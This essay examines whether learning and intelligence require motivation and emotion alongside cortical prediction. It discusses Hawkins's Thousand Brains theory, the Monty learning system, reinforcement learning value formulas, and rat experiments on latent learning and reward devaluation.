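# Whether learning and intelligence need motivation and emotion as well as cortical prediction

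## The question and the terms it needs

The neocortex is the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain, a few millimetres thick and central to perception, language and planning. Several theories treat it as a general-purpose system that learns by cortical prediction, meaning that it anticipates the next input and corrects its model when the input turns out different. Jeff Hawkins, a computer engineer turned brain theorist, concludes from this that engineers could build an intelligent machine by copying the way the neocortex learns and leaving out the drives and feelings that animals have. Other researchers think such a machine would lack something essential. The neurologist Antonio Damasio, for example, argues from evidence about patients with brain damage that good reasoning depends on emotion. The question is hard to settle partly because the phrase "intelligence requires motivation" can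 mean at least four different things.

### An animal at a fork

An animal at a fork in a path has learned from many trips that the left branch always leads to food and the right branch always leads to an electric shock. In symbols, P(food | left) = 1 and P(shock | right) = 1, where P(food | left) is the probability of food given a left turn. The animal can predict the outcome of either turn perfectly, but these predictions alone don't determine which way it will go, because they don't specify which outcome is better for it. If food has a value of +1 for the animal and shock has a value of −1, it will turn left. If the two values are reversed, it will turn right, even though its predictions are the same.

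Something close to that swap happens in real rats. Strong salt is unpleasant to a rat with enough sodium in its body, and so is a sound or taste that the rat has learned to associate with it. When the body runs short of sodium, the cue turns from negative to positive, according to *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. Animals respond differently to salt even if they have never been short of sodium before and have had no chance to relearn its value, as *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* points out. The change in the rat's body chemistry changes the value of the outcome while leaving the learned link from cue to salt intact.

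The word "requires" could apply to any of four jobs that the animal at the fork has to do, and motivation might matter for each of them. First, the animal has to form a world model, a learned representation from which a system can predict what will follow, including the results of its own actions. Here the model contains only two branches and two endings. Second, it has to select what to learn from. It could safely ignore most of the smells, draughts and pebbles on the path, but it had to walk down the right-hand branch at least once to find out about the shock. Third, it has to start to act. An animal that stays at the junction can predict its surroundings very well, perhaps better than one that walks, so predicting well does not by itself make an animal act. The same problem arises for thinking, since working out a route takes effort and something has to start that effort. Fourth, it has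 to choose between outcomes, which is what the plus and minus signs above were for. Someone can consistently believe that choosing needs motivation but that forming a world model does not.

Psychologists use levers to give rats a choice like the one at the fork. In separate sessions, the rats learn to press one lever for food pellets and another for sugar solution. The experimenters then let them eat as much as they like of one of the two, and afterwards offer both levers together for the first time. Neither lever delivers anything in this test, so the rats cannot learn by pressing that the food they have just filled up on has lost its appeal. They still press the lever for the other food more. *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation*, a modelling paper on these experiments, divides the behaviour into two capacities, anticipating what an action will produce and choosing between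 the anticipated outcomes by their current value.

Starting an action and choosing between actions can fail separately after brain damage, at least in rats pressing levers. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* (Griffiths, Morris and Balleine, 2014) reviews the experiments. Rats with lesions of the nucleus accumbens, a structure deep in the forebrain, worked less vigorously and reacted less when one food lost its value. But they still adjusted when the experimenters began giving out a food for free, so that pressing no longer made any difference to getting it, which means they still knew what their actions caused. In another experiment, researchers disconnected the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes, from the basolateral amygdala, which links value to the look and taste of particular rewards. Those rats could not update their choices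 when a reward lost its value, but they pressed as often and as quickly as healthy rats.

### Prediction, reward and value

A prediction error is the difference between the input that arrived and the input that the system expected:

prediction error = x − x̂

Here x is the actual input and x̂ (read "x-hat") is the forecast. After enough trips, the error is zero on both branches of the fork, so the rule "keep prediction error low" favors neither left nor right.

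Reward is a signal that marks an outcome as good or bad for the learner and can change its later behaviour. Value is the reward that a system expects from a state or an action over the future. The usual formula is

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where s is the current state, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E means "the average one should expect", and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. Suppose that the food is worth 1, that it arrives on the second step after the junction, and that γ is 0.9. Then a left turn has a value of 0.9 and a right turn, with a shock of −1 at the same distance, has −0.9.

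Learners can also be wrong about value. The reward prediction error is the reward received, plus the value now expected, minus the value expected before:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the state the learner has just reached. The two errors are easy to confuse and they come apart readily. If someone paints the left branch blue overnight, the animal meets a large prediction error and no reward prediction error, because it still expects the same food at the end. If the food is gone, it meets both.

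None of these formulas specifies where the rewards come from. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, takes them as given. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, notes that any bounded function from states to numbers can mathematically serve as the reward function. In the standard diagram of the theory, rewards come from a "critic" in the learner's environment. For a program, the programmer supplies this critic. Barto argues that an animal's critic is inside its nervous system, because the "environment" of the learning component includes the rest of the animal.

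### Motivation, and where it sits

Motivation is whatever starts, directs and sustains action or thought towards some outcomes over others. Barto describes an experiment by Mollenauer which shows that motivation covers more than reward. Rats that were hungry when they trained to run along an alley for food ran faster than rats that were well fed. This might only mean that hungry rats learn to run faster. But another group trained hungry and then ran the alley well fed, and these rats slowed down immediately, without first learning that food is less rewarding on a full stomach.

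Learning changes what an animal knows or can do, while performance is how much of that shows in its behaviour at a given moment. A rat that stands still in a maze may have failed to learn it, or may know it well and have no reason to run. Latent learning is learning without reward that shows in behaviour only when a reward is introduced. The psychologist Edward Tolman held that this kind of learning is unmotivated. If he was right, an animal in such cases needs motivation to perform but not to form its world model.

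Many learning methods adjust themselves whenever input differs from what was expected. Barto warns against confusing this with the idea that surprise motivates an animal to act. Learning from surprise and seeking it out are very different abilities when it comes to selecting what to learn from. A fixed camera connected to an error-correcting program learns from unexpected input but does not seek it out. Hungry rats, however, will under some conditions explore an unfamiliar space before they eat, and monkeys will press a bar for the chance to look out of a window.

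Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, count motivation among four properties that make up intelligence, alongside prediction, an understanding of causes and learning from experience. They include it because a purely predictive model has no ordering of good and bad among the patterns it handles. Yet the agent they imagine, a language model with access to the internet and the task of earning money, receives its goals from a cooperative human. They accept this because they think an "uncaring computer algorithm" that carries out instructions effectively could still be intelligent. That seems a fair use of the word "intelligent", but "motivation" here covers two things: the content of the goal, which the user supplies, and something inside the agent that must turn the request into a ranking of its options and keep it working for days. A program that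 could only predict text about earning money would not obviously have the second.

The brain does not neatly separate prediction in the neocortex from motivation below it. Subcortical systems, the structures below the cortex, regulate the body, drives and action. They include the brainstem, the hypothalamus and the basal ganglia (which include the nucleus accumbens). Some of them also release neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine or acetylcholine that change the responses or learning of many neurons at once. But parts of the cortex take part in valuing too. *Cortical areas needed for choosing actions based on desires* cites a range of studies in which orbitofrontal activity tracks the current subjective value of an outcome, while nearby cingulate cortex is active when a person or monkey learns what an action produces. Whether the cortex is enough for learning and intelligence is therefore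 a separate question from whether prediction is enough, and evidence on one is only partial evidence on the other.

### Emotion with and without feeling

Emotion here means a coordinated change in body, attention and readiness to act that evaluates a situation. A frightened animal's heart speeds up, its eyes fix on the threat and its muscles prepare to run, all at once. Valence is how good or bad something is for the system evaluating it, so fear has negative valence. Emotion and motivation are hard to separate. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, uses the example of fear, which is both a reaction to a stimulus and a push towards safety.

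Researchers disagree about whether an emotion must be felt to count as one. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux holds that the feeling is the emotion, and that verbal report is the best evidence for it. Berridge replies that people may define the word as they please, but that a claim about how minds work needs evidence, and that the evidence contradicts LeDoux's view. In one experiment, thirsty volunteers saw happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly to notice them. Their ratings of their own mood did not change, but after happy faces they poured and drank more of a fruit drink, and were willing to pay more for it, than after neutral faces. After angry faces, all three measures fell. Because happy and angry faces had opposite effects, Berridge argues that the reaction had valence and rejects the explanation that the faces merely made people more alert. He concedes that a glimpsed face does not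 produce a full emotion, so the experiment is stronger evidence for unfelt evaluation than for unfelt fear or joy.

LeDoux, Damasio and Berridge agree that the felt experience and the objective reaction need separate names. The following cases, which involve animals, patients and programs, test emotion only as a function. They test whether a learner needs something that evaluates situations and prepares it to respond, but they cannot show whether the learner must also feel anything.

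### Three positions

One position is that motivation is separable from intelligence. On this view, intelligence is the ability to learn and use a predictive model, and goals come from elsewhere, such as older brain structures or a human user. Removing the goals would not make the model any worse.

Another view is that intelligence needs motivation as a distinct part. A predictive model does not rank outcomes, so a system that has only this model will learn the wrong things, sit idle, or choose at random until a separate mechanism ranks outcomes.

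The remaining position is that nobody can tell evaluation and prediction apart, because evaluation is a kind of prediction. The value of a state is a forecast of reward, and the neuroscientist Karl Friston goes further, treating an animal's preferences as expectations about what it will sense.

AI researchers disagree along similar lines. Steven Byrnes expects brain-like AI to need a motivational part, while Yoshua Bengio proposes a system that would explain and predict without goals of its own.

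The claim that evaluation is prediction has some experimental support. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) examined a program that had learned by reinforcement to play Crafter, a survival game. The researchers altered one feature of a game state at a time, holding everything else fixed, and recorded how the program's value estimate changed. They conclude that after long training the value estimate comes to contain a world model. A change in the estimate shows that the program responds to the altered feature, which is a weaker result than showing that the next game state can be read from the estimate. The general point is still plausible, because forecasting reward well requires some knowledge of how the world works.

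The argument that value is a prediction does not show that reward is one too. The Crafter program learned to forecast points that someone else had decided to award. If the sign of every point were reversed, the correct forecasts would reverse too, even though the rules of the game stayed the same. So the argument accounts for only half of what "evaluation" covers. Extending it to reward requires something like Friston's stronger claim, that the animal at the fork goes left because it expects to find itself fed. The disagreement is then about where that expectation came from, and whether the animal could ever unlearn it from experience of the right-hand branch.

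### Taking one ingredient away

Prediction and motivation constantly work together in a healthy animal. When a rat finds food in a maze, an observer can credit its model of the maze or its hunger, but the rat's success alone does not show which was responsible. Cases where one of the two is missing are more useful. If a learner still forms a world model without reward, then reward is not necessary for forming one. The model is not sufficient for action if a learner stops acting while its model is intact.

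Natural brain damage and surgery rarely remove one ingredient without affecting others. *Cortical areas needed for choosing actions based on desires* notes that isolated damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area involved in valuing goals, is rare in humans. A lost region may also have done several jobs.

A subtler problem is that the experimenter can supply the missing part unnoticed. *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning in a proportion of individuals* describes a human version of the lever test. Participants tilt a vending machine left or right with a joystick, and must answer six questions in a row correctly to show they know which tilt yields which outcome. The experimenters then tell them that one outcome is now worth fewer credits, and watch which way they tilt while the machine gives no feedback. This is a good test of whether people can use a value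 to make a choice, but the experimenters told them the value, whereas the rats valued the food less because they were full.

The same thing happens with software. A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, before any training on rewards or instructions. People's motivation still contributes to its good answers, even though the model looks like prediction without motivation. Someone typed the question that prompted the answer, and the model learned from text that people had found worth writing and engineers had found worth keeping.

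## Hawkins's theory of the neocortex and the Monty system

Jeff Hawkins, a founder of the handheld computer companies Palm and Handspring, set up the Redwood Neuroscience Institute in 2002 to look for a general theory of the brain. He published his theory in *On Intelligence* (2004), written with the science journalist Sandra Blakeslee, and revised it in *A Thousand Brains* (2021). He and his colleagues have since built a program called Monty, based on the revised theory. Monty learns without any reward signal, and its code is public, so it is a good case for checking whether a learner can do without motivation or whether its programmers wrote some in.

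### Memory and prediction

Hawkins starts from the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's observation that the neocortex looks much the same everywhere. The regions for vision, touch and language have similar layers of cells with similar connections. Hawkins infers that they all run the same procedure on different inputs, and he thinks this procedure is closer to remembering than to calculating. In the abstract of his lecture *Understanding the brain as a memory system* (Princeton University, 2005), he describes the brain as a memory that stores sequences of events and their nested relationships, and uses them to predict.

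A familiar song shows how this memory-prediction framework is meant to work. A low region of the cortex receives a stream of notes and stores each recurring run of notes as a sequence. When a stored sequence occurs again, the region sends a single stable pattern, which Hawkins calls a "name", to the region above. That region stores sequences of names, so it can learn that the verse leads into the chorus. The patterns change more slowly at each higher level, and near the top one pattern can stand for the whole song while the notes at the bottom change several times a second.

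A fragment, such as a few notes from the middle of the chorus, is enough to recall the whole stored sequence, including the part the listener hasn't heard yet. The higher region then sends its expectation down, and the lower regions predict particular notes before they arrive. As long as the notes match, only the sequence's name needs to travel up.

If the singer suddenly changes the tune, the lower region can no longer give the input the expected name, so it sends a fuller description upwards. The higher region tries other interpretations, perhaps a live version or a different song with the same opening, and sends down new predictions for each. An event that matches nothing stored in the cortex reaches the hippocampus, a structure central to forming new memories, which Hawkins places at the top of the hierarchy. The hippocampus stores the event, and if it happens often enough, lower regions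 learn it too. Movement has its own hierarchy, which runs from abstract plans down to muscle commands and is closely tied to the sensory one.

This is a fairly complete outline of how a brain could form a world model, and reward plays no part in it. It also partly explains how a learner selects what to learn from, because surprising input gets more processing than expected input, but it doesn't explain why the listener put the song on.

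### Columns that learn whole objects

In the 2004 theory, only the higher levels of the neocortex represent a coffee cup as a whole, after lower regions have picked out its edges and curves. In *A Thousand Brains*, small units called cortical columns, found throughout the neocortex, each learn the whole cup. Hawkins compares the columns to grains of rice standing side by side. He said in an interview for the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Jeff Hawkins*, that a human brain has about 150,000 of them.

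A column connected to one fingertip receives input from only a small patch of the cup at a time, so it has to learn the cup through movement. It uses a reference frame, a set of coordinates fixed to the object. When the finger touches the rim, the column stores "curved edge" at that location. When the finger slides down a few centimetres, the column updates the location and stores "smooth wall" there. After enough touches, it has a three-dimensional model of which features are at which locations.

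The Thousand Brains Project's *FAQ* defends this idea with an argument about prediction. The eyes jump about three times a second and can jump in any direction, so a column that had learned only which input usually follows which would often be wrong about the next one. A column that takes the movement into account can do much better. If it can predict what it will sense after any movement across an object, the *FAQ* argues, it must contain a model of that object. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on single columns predicting that well. The project's researchers themselves present whole-object models in the first visual area of the cortex as a prediction of the theory, and they say they don't know exactly what the "objects" there would be.

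Columns reach agreement by voting. A fingertip on a smooth curved surface could be touching a cup, a bottle or a vase. If several fingers touch the object at once, their columns can compare candidates over long-range connections and settle on the object that fits what all the fingers feel. Hawkins believes that people are conscious only of the result of the vote. The theory still allows for hierarchy, since an object such as a car can contain other objects, such as wheels. But according to *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (2025), the long-range connections of the neocortex form a "heterarchy", an arrangement without a single ranking from bottom to top.

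Hawkins also changed the role he gives prediction between the two books. Publishers Weekly's review of *On Intelligence* quotes him as calling the ability to predict the future "the crux of intelligence". In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he defines intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world, and adds, "Prediction is not the goal of the model." Prediction serves to reveal the model's mistakes. If a water bottle turns out to be hot, or its cap turns the wrong way, the surprise draws attention to the bottle and the model changes.

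In the newer theory, learning also depends on movement. Hawkins says that people learn a new house by walking from room to room and opening the doors. The Monty researchers support the general point with a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein, in which kittens that had no active part in their own movement failed to develop normal vision. This dependence on movement leaves the newer theory more open than the old one to questions about motivation. Someone could learn a song while sitting still but would have to move around a house to learn much about it, and the account of what happens inside a column does not explain why people move.

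### The map argument

Hawkins argues in *A Thousand Brains* that goals are separate from intelligence. He compares the neocortex to a map, which "has no motivations on its own". A street map is equally useful to a customer and a robber looking for the bank. Similarly, he says, a model of the world can be used to work out how to achieve a goal, but it has no goals of its own. Engineers who copied the neocortex would have to add motivations deliberately, which is one reason Hawkins does not expect intelligent machines to turn against people.

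Hawkins is right that a model does not determine what its user wants, as with the animal at the fork. But his comparison with a map works well for a finished model and much less well for a learner that is still building one. Before a town's map can be printed, a surveyor has to choose which streets to walk down, and on Hawkins's own theory the neocortex has to make its map by moving a body around.

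The argument also depends a good deal on its definition of intelligence. If intelligence is the ability to learn a model, then motivation is not part of it, regardless of how brains work. But whether a learner without motivation would end up with a good model is a factual question that can't be settled by definition. Hawkins does want his machines to have some goals. He remarks that nobody would want to send robot builders to Mars and then find them lying in the sun all day.

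### The tigers in the field

Hawkins uses an imagined conversation to explain how a neocortex without wishes could guide an animal that has them. The "old brain", his name for everything outside the neocortex, says that it is hungry and wants food. The neocortex replies that two places nearby had food in the past. One route follows a river, and the other crosses an open field where tigers live. The neocortex mentions the tigers as calmly as it mentions the river. The old brain, however, associates tigers with danger and releases neuromodulators and the stress hormone cortisol, which in effect tell the neocortex to stop thinking whatever it was just thinking.

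Hawkins uses the story to show that the neocortex contributes facts and the old brain contributes values, but in it the old brain also directs much of the animal's thinking. Its hunger starts the search and determines which part of the model the animal consults. The neocortex presumably stores many other facts about the area, such as where to find shade, that the animal doesn't think about. The old brain then chooses between the routes by interrupting a thought before the animal has taken a step, so motivation steers planning as well as action. A longer plan would involve many such interruptions, and each would change what the animal thought of next.

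In the story, then, the neocortex needs something else to start it thinking and to choose between outcomes, but it can form its model alone, because the tigers live in the field whether or not the animal is hungry. However, the neuromodulators that stop the plan could also change what the neocortex remembers about the field, so it may not form the model alone either.

The conversation also doesn't explain how people learn to connect concepts with their value, a difficult step that Hawkins's theory needs to account for. In his account, the neocortex recognises things, so the old brain must react to a pattern of cortical activity without understanding what the pattern represents. Evolution might have provided a reaction to large predators, but it cannot have provided one to a letter from the tax office, which can make a person's heart race only because the person has learned what it means.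 Steven Byrnes, who calls the evaluating part of such a system the "Judge", regards explaining this learning as a major open problem for anyone who wants to build one.

Hawkins seems to have recognised this gap some years earlier. In *Volition, Goal-Oriented Behavior, and the Future of HTM*, a user of his company's forum recalls a 2014 question session in which Hawkins said that the cortex presents possible movements to the basal ganglia, which choose one. He reportedly added that he did not know how they choose, or how to build goal-oriented behaviour into software. This account is second-hand, but it fits the division of labour in the tiger story.

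### How Monty learns an object

Monty is named after Mountcastle. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) describes its design. A sensor module senses a small patch of an object and sends a message containing a pose (a location and an orientation) and features such as colour. A learning module, the software counterpart of a cortical column, uses these messages to build models of objects. At present each model is a graph, a set of points in three-dimensional space with features attached. A motor system moves the sensor. All the parts use the same message format, so engineers can combine them freely, and one module's output ("this is a wheel") can become another module's input.

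Monty learns by storing each feature it senses with the location where it senses it. Each new observation changes only a small part of one model, so Monty can add a model of a new mug without disturbing its model of a stapler. Most neural networks adjust connections throughout the network as they learn, and they tend to overwrite earlier learning when they move on to new material.

To recognise an object, a learning module keeps track of thousands of hypotheses at once. Each hypothesis specifies an object, the way the object is turned, and the sensor's location on it. When the sensor moves, every hypothesis implies a new location on its object:

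x′ = x + R⁻¹d

Here x is the old location in the object's own coordinates, d is the sensor's movement through the room, and R is the object's hypothesized rotation. R⁻¹ undoes that rotation, so that "five centimetres to the left in the room" becomes, for example, "five centimetres towards the handle". Suppose the sensor starts on a curved rim and moves down. If the object is a tall mug, the sensor should meet a smooth wall at the new location, but if it is a shallow bowl, the sensor should have gone past the edge. Finding a wall therefore supports the mug hypothesis and weakens the bowl hypothesis. Many robots use a similar method to work out where they are in a building.

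Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, tested whether Monty could identify household objects from the standard YCB dataset and work out their poses. They report that it recognised objects robustly, including in poses it had not met during training, and that it relied mainly on overall shape, whereas neural networks for vision often rely on surface texture. It also detected symmetry, as when a plain bowl looks the same from every side. Voting between modules made recognition faster. Monty learned quickly and continually, and they judge that it compares favourably with current neural networks in both respects and in the computation it needs.

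Leadholm and colleagues call the system "nascent", and its task is narrow, but the result bears directly on the first of the four jobs. Monty formed models that predict what its sensor will find after a movement, so to a modest extent they predict the results of its own actions. The researchers stress that they wanted it to learn general-purpose models "even in the absence of rewards", and they leave the combination with reinforcement learning to later work. However, when Monty examines a mug, it chooses only how to look at it. The tests cannot show how such a system would decide between a mug and a bowl if it could have only one.

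### Where Monty's motivation comes from

When a visitor to the project's forum asked about motivation, a team member replied in *Does Monty Need a Motivation to Drive Model Learning?* that Monty currently moves in order to recognise objects or build models of them, and that each learning module has a simple internal "motivation" to do these two things. The programmers supply this motivation as fixed rules for movement, or policies. One policy moves the sensor systematically over an object to learn it, and another explores the surface rapidly to recognise it. An episode typically ends once Monty has recognised the object.

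The team member suggests that without any outside drive, a module's default motivation is to predict what it is seeing and, if it doesn't understand it, to learn about it. In later versions, goals should usually come from other modules as goal states, which describe how things ought to be. In the team member's example, a module that knows about coffee machines might receive the goal state "brewed coffee is in the machine" and break it into smaller goals for other modules. The request for coffee might have come from a module whose goal is to reduce the agent's mental fatigue.

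The chain of goals needs a starting point, and a model can represent fatigue without having a preference for avoiding it. The team member accepts that the brain's top-level goals probably come from "old brain" structures such as the hypothalamus and basal ganglia, and says that a human programmer might set them in Monty. Goal states would then do part of what motivation does in an animal, by passing a goal on and dividing it into steps, but the preference behind the goal would be the programmer's.

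The present version of Monty already meets a loose definition of motivation. Something starts its movements, directs them over the surface and usually keeps them going until it recognises the object. Monty also uses its own models to guide where it looks. If it had narrowed an object down to a mug or a tin can, for example, the most useful move would be to the place where the mug's handle should be. Because it moves to seek information, Monty has a small amount of motivation, which its programmers wrote by hand.

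Hawkins could reply that this hardly counts as motivation. A dishwasher also starts, follows a program and stops when the plates are clean, and few people would call it motivated. This reply has some merit, because Monty's scanning policy doesn't depend on any evaluation of the object, and no reward or punishment later changes what Monty tends to do. Monty would probably still work if a person moved the sensor instead, provided that the program still received the sensor's position. To form a model, Monty needs varied input and information about how its sensor has moved, and neither has to come from a drive.

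The harder problem is choosing what to examine. The researchers make this choice for Monty by giving it an object to explore. A scanning rule works well when the only object is a mug. But a furnished house has thousands of surfaces, and a module that learned about whatever it didn't yet understand could spend days on the pattern of the carpet. An animal with limited time needs some way to decide that the kitchen matters more, and neither the scanning rule nor the default motivation to predict provides one.

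An example in the Thousand Brains Project's FAQ has the same gap. Its researchers point out that a child who learned to ride a bicycle only by trial, error and reward might need thousands of years of random movements near the bicycle. Real children watch their parents, listen to explanations and understand pedalling before they start. The researchers conclude that people learn such models without reward, and they cite Edward Tolman's experiments with rats. The example is convincing evidence that a model is valuable, but a child who watches a parent ride is already paying attention to the right thing, quite possibly because the child wants to ride. The researchers do leave room for reinforcement learning later on, in what they call the "sub-cortical" parts of the system, where it could refine movements through practice.

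### Which predictions to make

Before Monty existed, the AI researcher Goertzel (2004) raised a more general version of the carpet problem in *On Biological and Digital Intelligence*, a warm review of *On Intelligence*. He agreed that minds work by memory and prediction, but objected that Hawkins did not explain how a mind chooses which predictions to make. A person in a kitchen could try to predict when the kettle will boil, how many crumbs are under the toaster, or whether the next car outside will be red. Goertzel argued that for anything beyond trivial predictions, there are very many reasonably simple patterns a mind could look for, so it needs either specific goals or a specific inductive bias to guide the search. An inductive bias is a built-in tendency to consider some kinds of pattern before others, and in animals it could come from their genes.

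Goertzel's argument doesn't prove that learning needs motivation, because it leaves open that a learner with a strong enough inductive bias might manage without goals. Hawkins's later work can be read as choosing this alternative. Reference frames are a strong inductive bias because they restrict a column to patterns of features at locations in space. Clay and colleagues give this as one reason Monty can learn quickly. Monty's results suggest that the approach works for the shapes of household objects.

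Space is less useful for deciding which object or question deserves attention. Hawkins and his colleagues believe that columns also use reference frames for abstract subjects, including mathematics. Even if they do, a mathematician can move from any theorem to an enormous number of others, most of them dull, and the reference frame does not determine which to pursue. A bias towards simple or surprising results might guide the choice instead of a goal, but it is hard to say how such a bias differs from an interest, which is a kind of motivation.

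Part of the disagreement is about how to define intelligence. Goertzel defines an intelligent system as one that achieves complex goals in complex environments, so by his definition a system without goals could not be intelligent. Hawkins's definition does not require goals. The point about search holds under either definition, because it concerns how a learner finds good predictions among so many possible ones.

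Feldman, Perlis and Taylor reviewed the book in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Hawkins's *Response to reviews by Feldman, Perlis, Taylor* (2005) answered all three in the same volume.

### Old brain and new brain

Hawkins's picture of a new brain wrapped around an old one has critics. In the 2020 paper *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*, Joseph Cesario and colleagues reject the idea that evolution added new brain structures on top of older ones and that these additions brought more complex mental abilities. They say neurobiologists abandoned this idea long ago, although psychology textbooks still repeat it.

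Hawkins describes a crocodile's brain as roughly equivalent to a human one without a proper neocortex. This comparison is flawed because crocodiles and birds have a pallium, a region closely related to the mammalian neocortex, and simple forms of the pallium go back to very early vertebrates. The neocortex is a distinctive mammalian version of this older structure. The cerebellum and thalamus, which Hawkins counts as old, also grew during human evolution and are much larger in humans than in chimpanzees.

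The map argument could hold even if Hawkins is wrong about evolutionary age, because a neocortex as old as the brainstem might still contain a model without motivation. A more serious problem for Hawkins is that supposedly old structures, such as the thalamus, hippocampus, basal ganglia and cerebellum, all seem to contribute to abilities that he credits to the neocortex. His own theory also depends on older structures, because a column learns through movement and needs the motor regions below the neocortex to produce it. Clay and colleagues note that every area of the neocortex, including those that anatomists traditionally regard as sensory, sends signals to these regions.

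Byrnes has proposed dividing the brain by whether its parts depend on learning, rather than by their evolutionary age. The neocortex, the hippocampus, the amygdala, and parts of the basal ganglia, thalamus and cerebellum start with almost no built-in knowledge and become useful by learning. The brainstem and hypothalamus contain reactions that the animal does not have to learn. This division keeps Hawkins's idea of a general learning system that inborn drives steer, without claiming that the learning system evolved recently.

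The new line also changes what we can conclude from the map argument. The amygdala and basal ganglia help animals learn what things are worth, and both now fall at least partly on the learning side, so that side contains learned values as well as a model of the world. In the tiger story, the learning side would hold the knowledge that tigers are dangerous as well as where they live. The inborn side would supply the reactions to pain and injury from which the animal learned to treat tigers as bad. An engineer who copied only the learning side would have a machine that could learn to value almost anything, but would still have to decide what should count as good or bad for it.

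## Rats and mice that learn without reward

When Edward Tolman began the rat experiments that the Thousand Brains Project cites, many psychologists thought that learning required reward. Edward Thorndike had proposed in 1911 that animals learn nothing without reinforcement, a consequence such as food that makes an action more likely in future. If he was right, a rat that wanders through a maze and finds nothing at the end should learn nothing. H. C. Blodgett published an experiment in 1929 that seemed to contradict him, and Tolman and C. H. Honzik followed it with a better-known one in 1930.

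### Tolman and Honzik's maze

The maze was a chain of T-shaped junctions. At each junction one arm led onwards and the other was a blind alley, and one-way doors kept the rats from going back. Each rat ran the maze once a day, and the experimenters counted its wrong turns as errors. All the rats were hungry, according to the group labels in Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction*. The three groups differed in whether and when they found food in the goal box (Ormrod, 2008, *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques*). One group found food there every day, another never did, and the third found none for ten days and then found food from day 11 onwards.

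The rats that always got food made steadily fewer errors. The rats that never got food improved only slightly over 17 days, according to Macmillan's *Latent Learning*. The third group improved just as slowly for the first ten days. Then, on day 12, after a single meal in the goal box, its errors fell to the level of the always-fed group. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* describes the two groups as level from then on, while Ormrod thinks the late-fed rats did slightly better. The late-fed rats also became faster than the always-fed rats at reaching the food, according to *Tell me why*, a review of research on memory for events.

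Tolman and Honzik took two of the three groups from another study that they published the same year. This makes the comparison between groups a little less secure, but the drop from day 11 to day 12 was measured within the third group.

The late-fed rats first found food at the end of the maze on day 11, so they started day 12 with only one rewarded run. The always-fed rats had had the same number of rewarded runs at the start of day 2, when most of their improvement was still to come. But on day 12 the late-fed rats performed much like the always-fed rats did that day, so they must have learned a good deal during the ten days without food.

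During those ten days, however, the rats kept entering blind alleys. They did not use whatever they knew about the maze to run efficiently until they were rewarded. Tolman concluded that reward affects performance rather than learning.

Ormrod describes another experiment from the period, by Elliott, in which performance changed in the opposite direction. One group of rats ran a maze for bran mash, which rats love, and another ran it for sunflower seeds, which they find less appealing. The bran group ran faster. On the tenth day Elliott gave the bran group sunflower seeds too, and they became slower than the rats that had received seeds all along. They presumably still knew the route but slowed down because the food was worse than they expected.

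"Latent" is a slightly misleading name for this kind of learning, because some of it was visible from the start. Even the rats that never found food improved. When Reynolds repeated Blodgett's experiment, the rats improved before any food appeared, and in other work rats learned to avoid blind alleys within fifteen minutes. So the rats had some reason to prefer the direct route even when it led to an empty box, and critics of Tolman's conclusion have suggested several.

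### Removal, hunger and exploration

In *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, Jensen (2006) reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks. Many state that these experiments proved unequivocally that learning does not need reinforcement, and that no behaviourist theory could explain the results. Jensen considers both claims wrong. He also says the textbooks wrongly describe B. F. Skinner, the best-known behaviourist, as having held that learning needs reinforcement. A National Academy of Sciences memoir of Tolman (2024) claims only that his work exposed ambiguities and confusions in the belief that rewards are necessary.

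Release from the maze may be a hidden reward, and *Tell me why* attributes the unfed rats' small improvement to it. An experimenter who lifts a rat out of the goal box at the end of each run may be rewarding it for getting there.

*Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) describes an experiment by Karn and Munn on five groups of rats. One group explored an empty maze for five days, and each trial ended when the rat reached the place where food would later be. A second group explored for the same length of time, but the experimenters removed these rats from wherever they happened to be. Two more groups got used to confinement without exploring the maze, and the fifth had no preparation. Once food was available, the rats that had finished at the future food site learned best, but those removed from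 arbitrary places still learned better than the three groups that had not explored.

Removal from an arbitrary place follows wrong turns as often as right ones, so it could not have taught those rats the way to the food. The two groups that only got used to confinement also make it unlikely that the explorers did better merely because they were calmer about being shut in.

Rats that finished at the food site may still have done better because removal was somewhat rewarding, or because they knew more about the part of the maze that later mattered. Menezes and colleagues built a computer model that learned the layout of a maze with the reward set to zero, and it reproduced this advantage. An earlier model by other researchers had shown no benefit from exploration that ended in arbitrary places, so reproducing the whole pattern was not trivial. However, to imitate the time a real rat spends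 shut in the goal box, Menezes and colleagues gave the simulated rats in the first condition extra practice at representing that location. The model shows that the advantage could arise without reward, but not whether it did in the rats.

Sutherland and Linggard found something similar in rats swimming in a pool with a hidden platform. Some rats had first swum with the platform in the wrong place, while others had swum only in a different pool in another room. When the platform was in its final position, the misled rats took longer to find it at first, but once they had found it, they quickly overtook the others. Reaching a platform is rewarding for a swimming rat, so this experiment does not remove reward. But it suggests that the misled rats had learned about the pool as a whole as well as the platform's earlier position.

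Tolman and Honzik's design cannot rule out the possibility that hunger helped the rats learn. The rats that found no food in the goal box were still hungry, and a hungry rat might notice more of its surroundings than a full one. To separate learning from the need for food, researchers would have to use animals that lacked nothing during the learning period.

Exploration is even harder to remove. Rats will patrol a system of tunnels even if they have never found food there, so something other than an expectation of food must lead them to walk through a maze. A rat that stayed in the start box would have learned very little about the maze, even if it were capable of latent learning. Tolman's results are therefore compatible with the view that learning requires motivation, provided that motivation includes curiosity.

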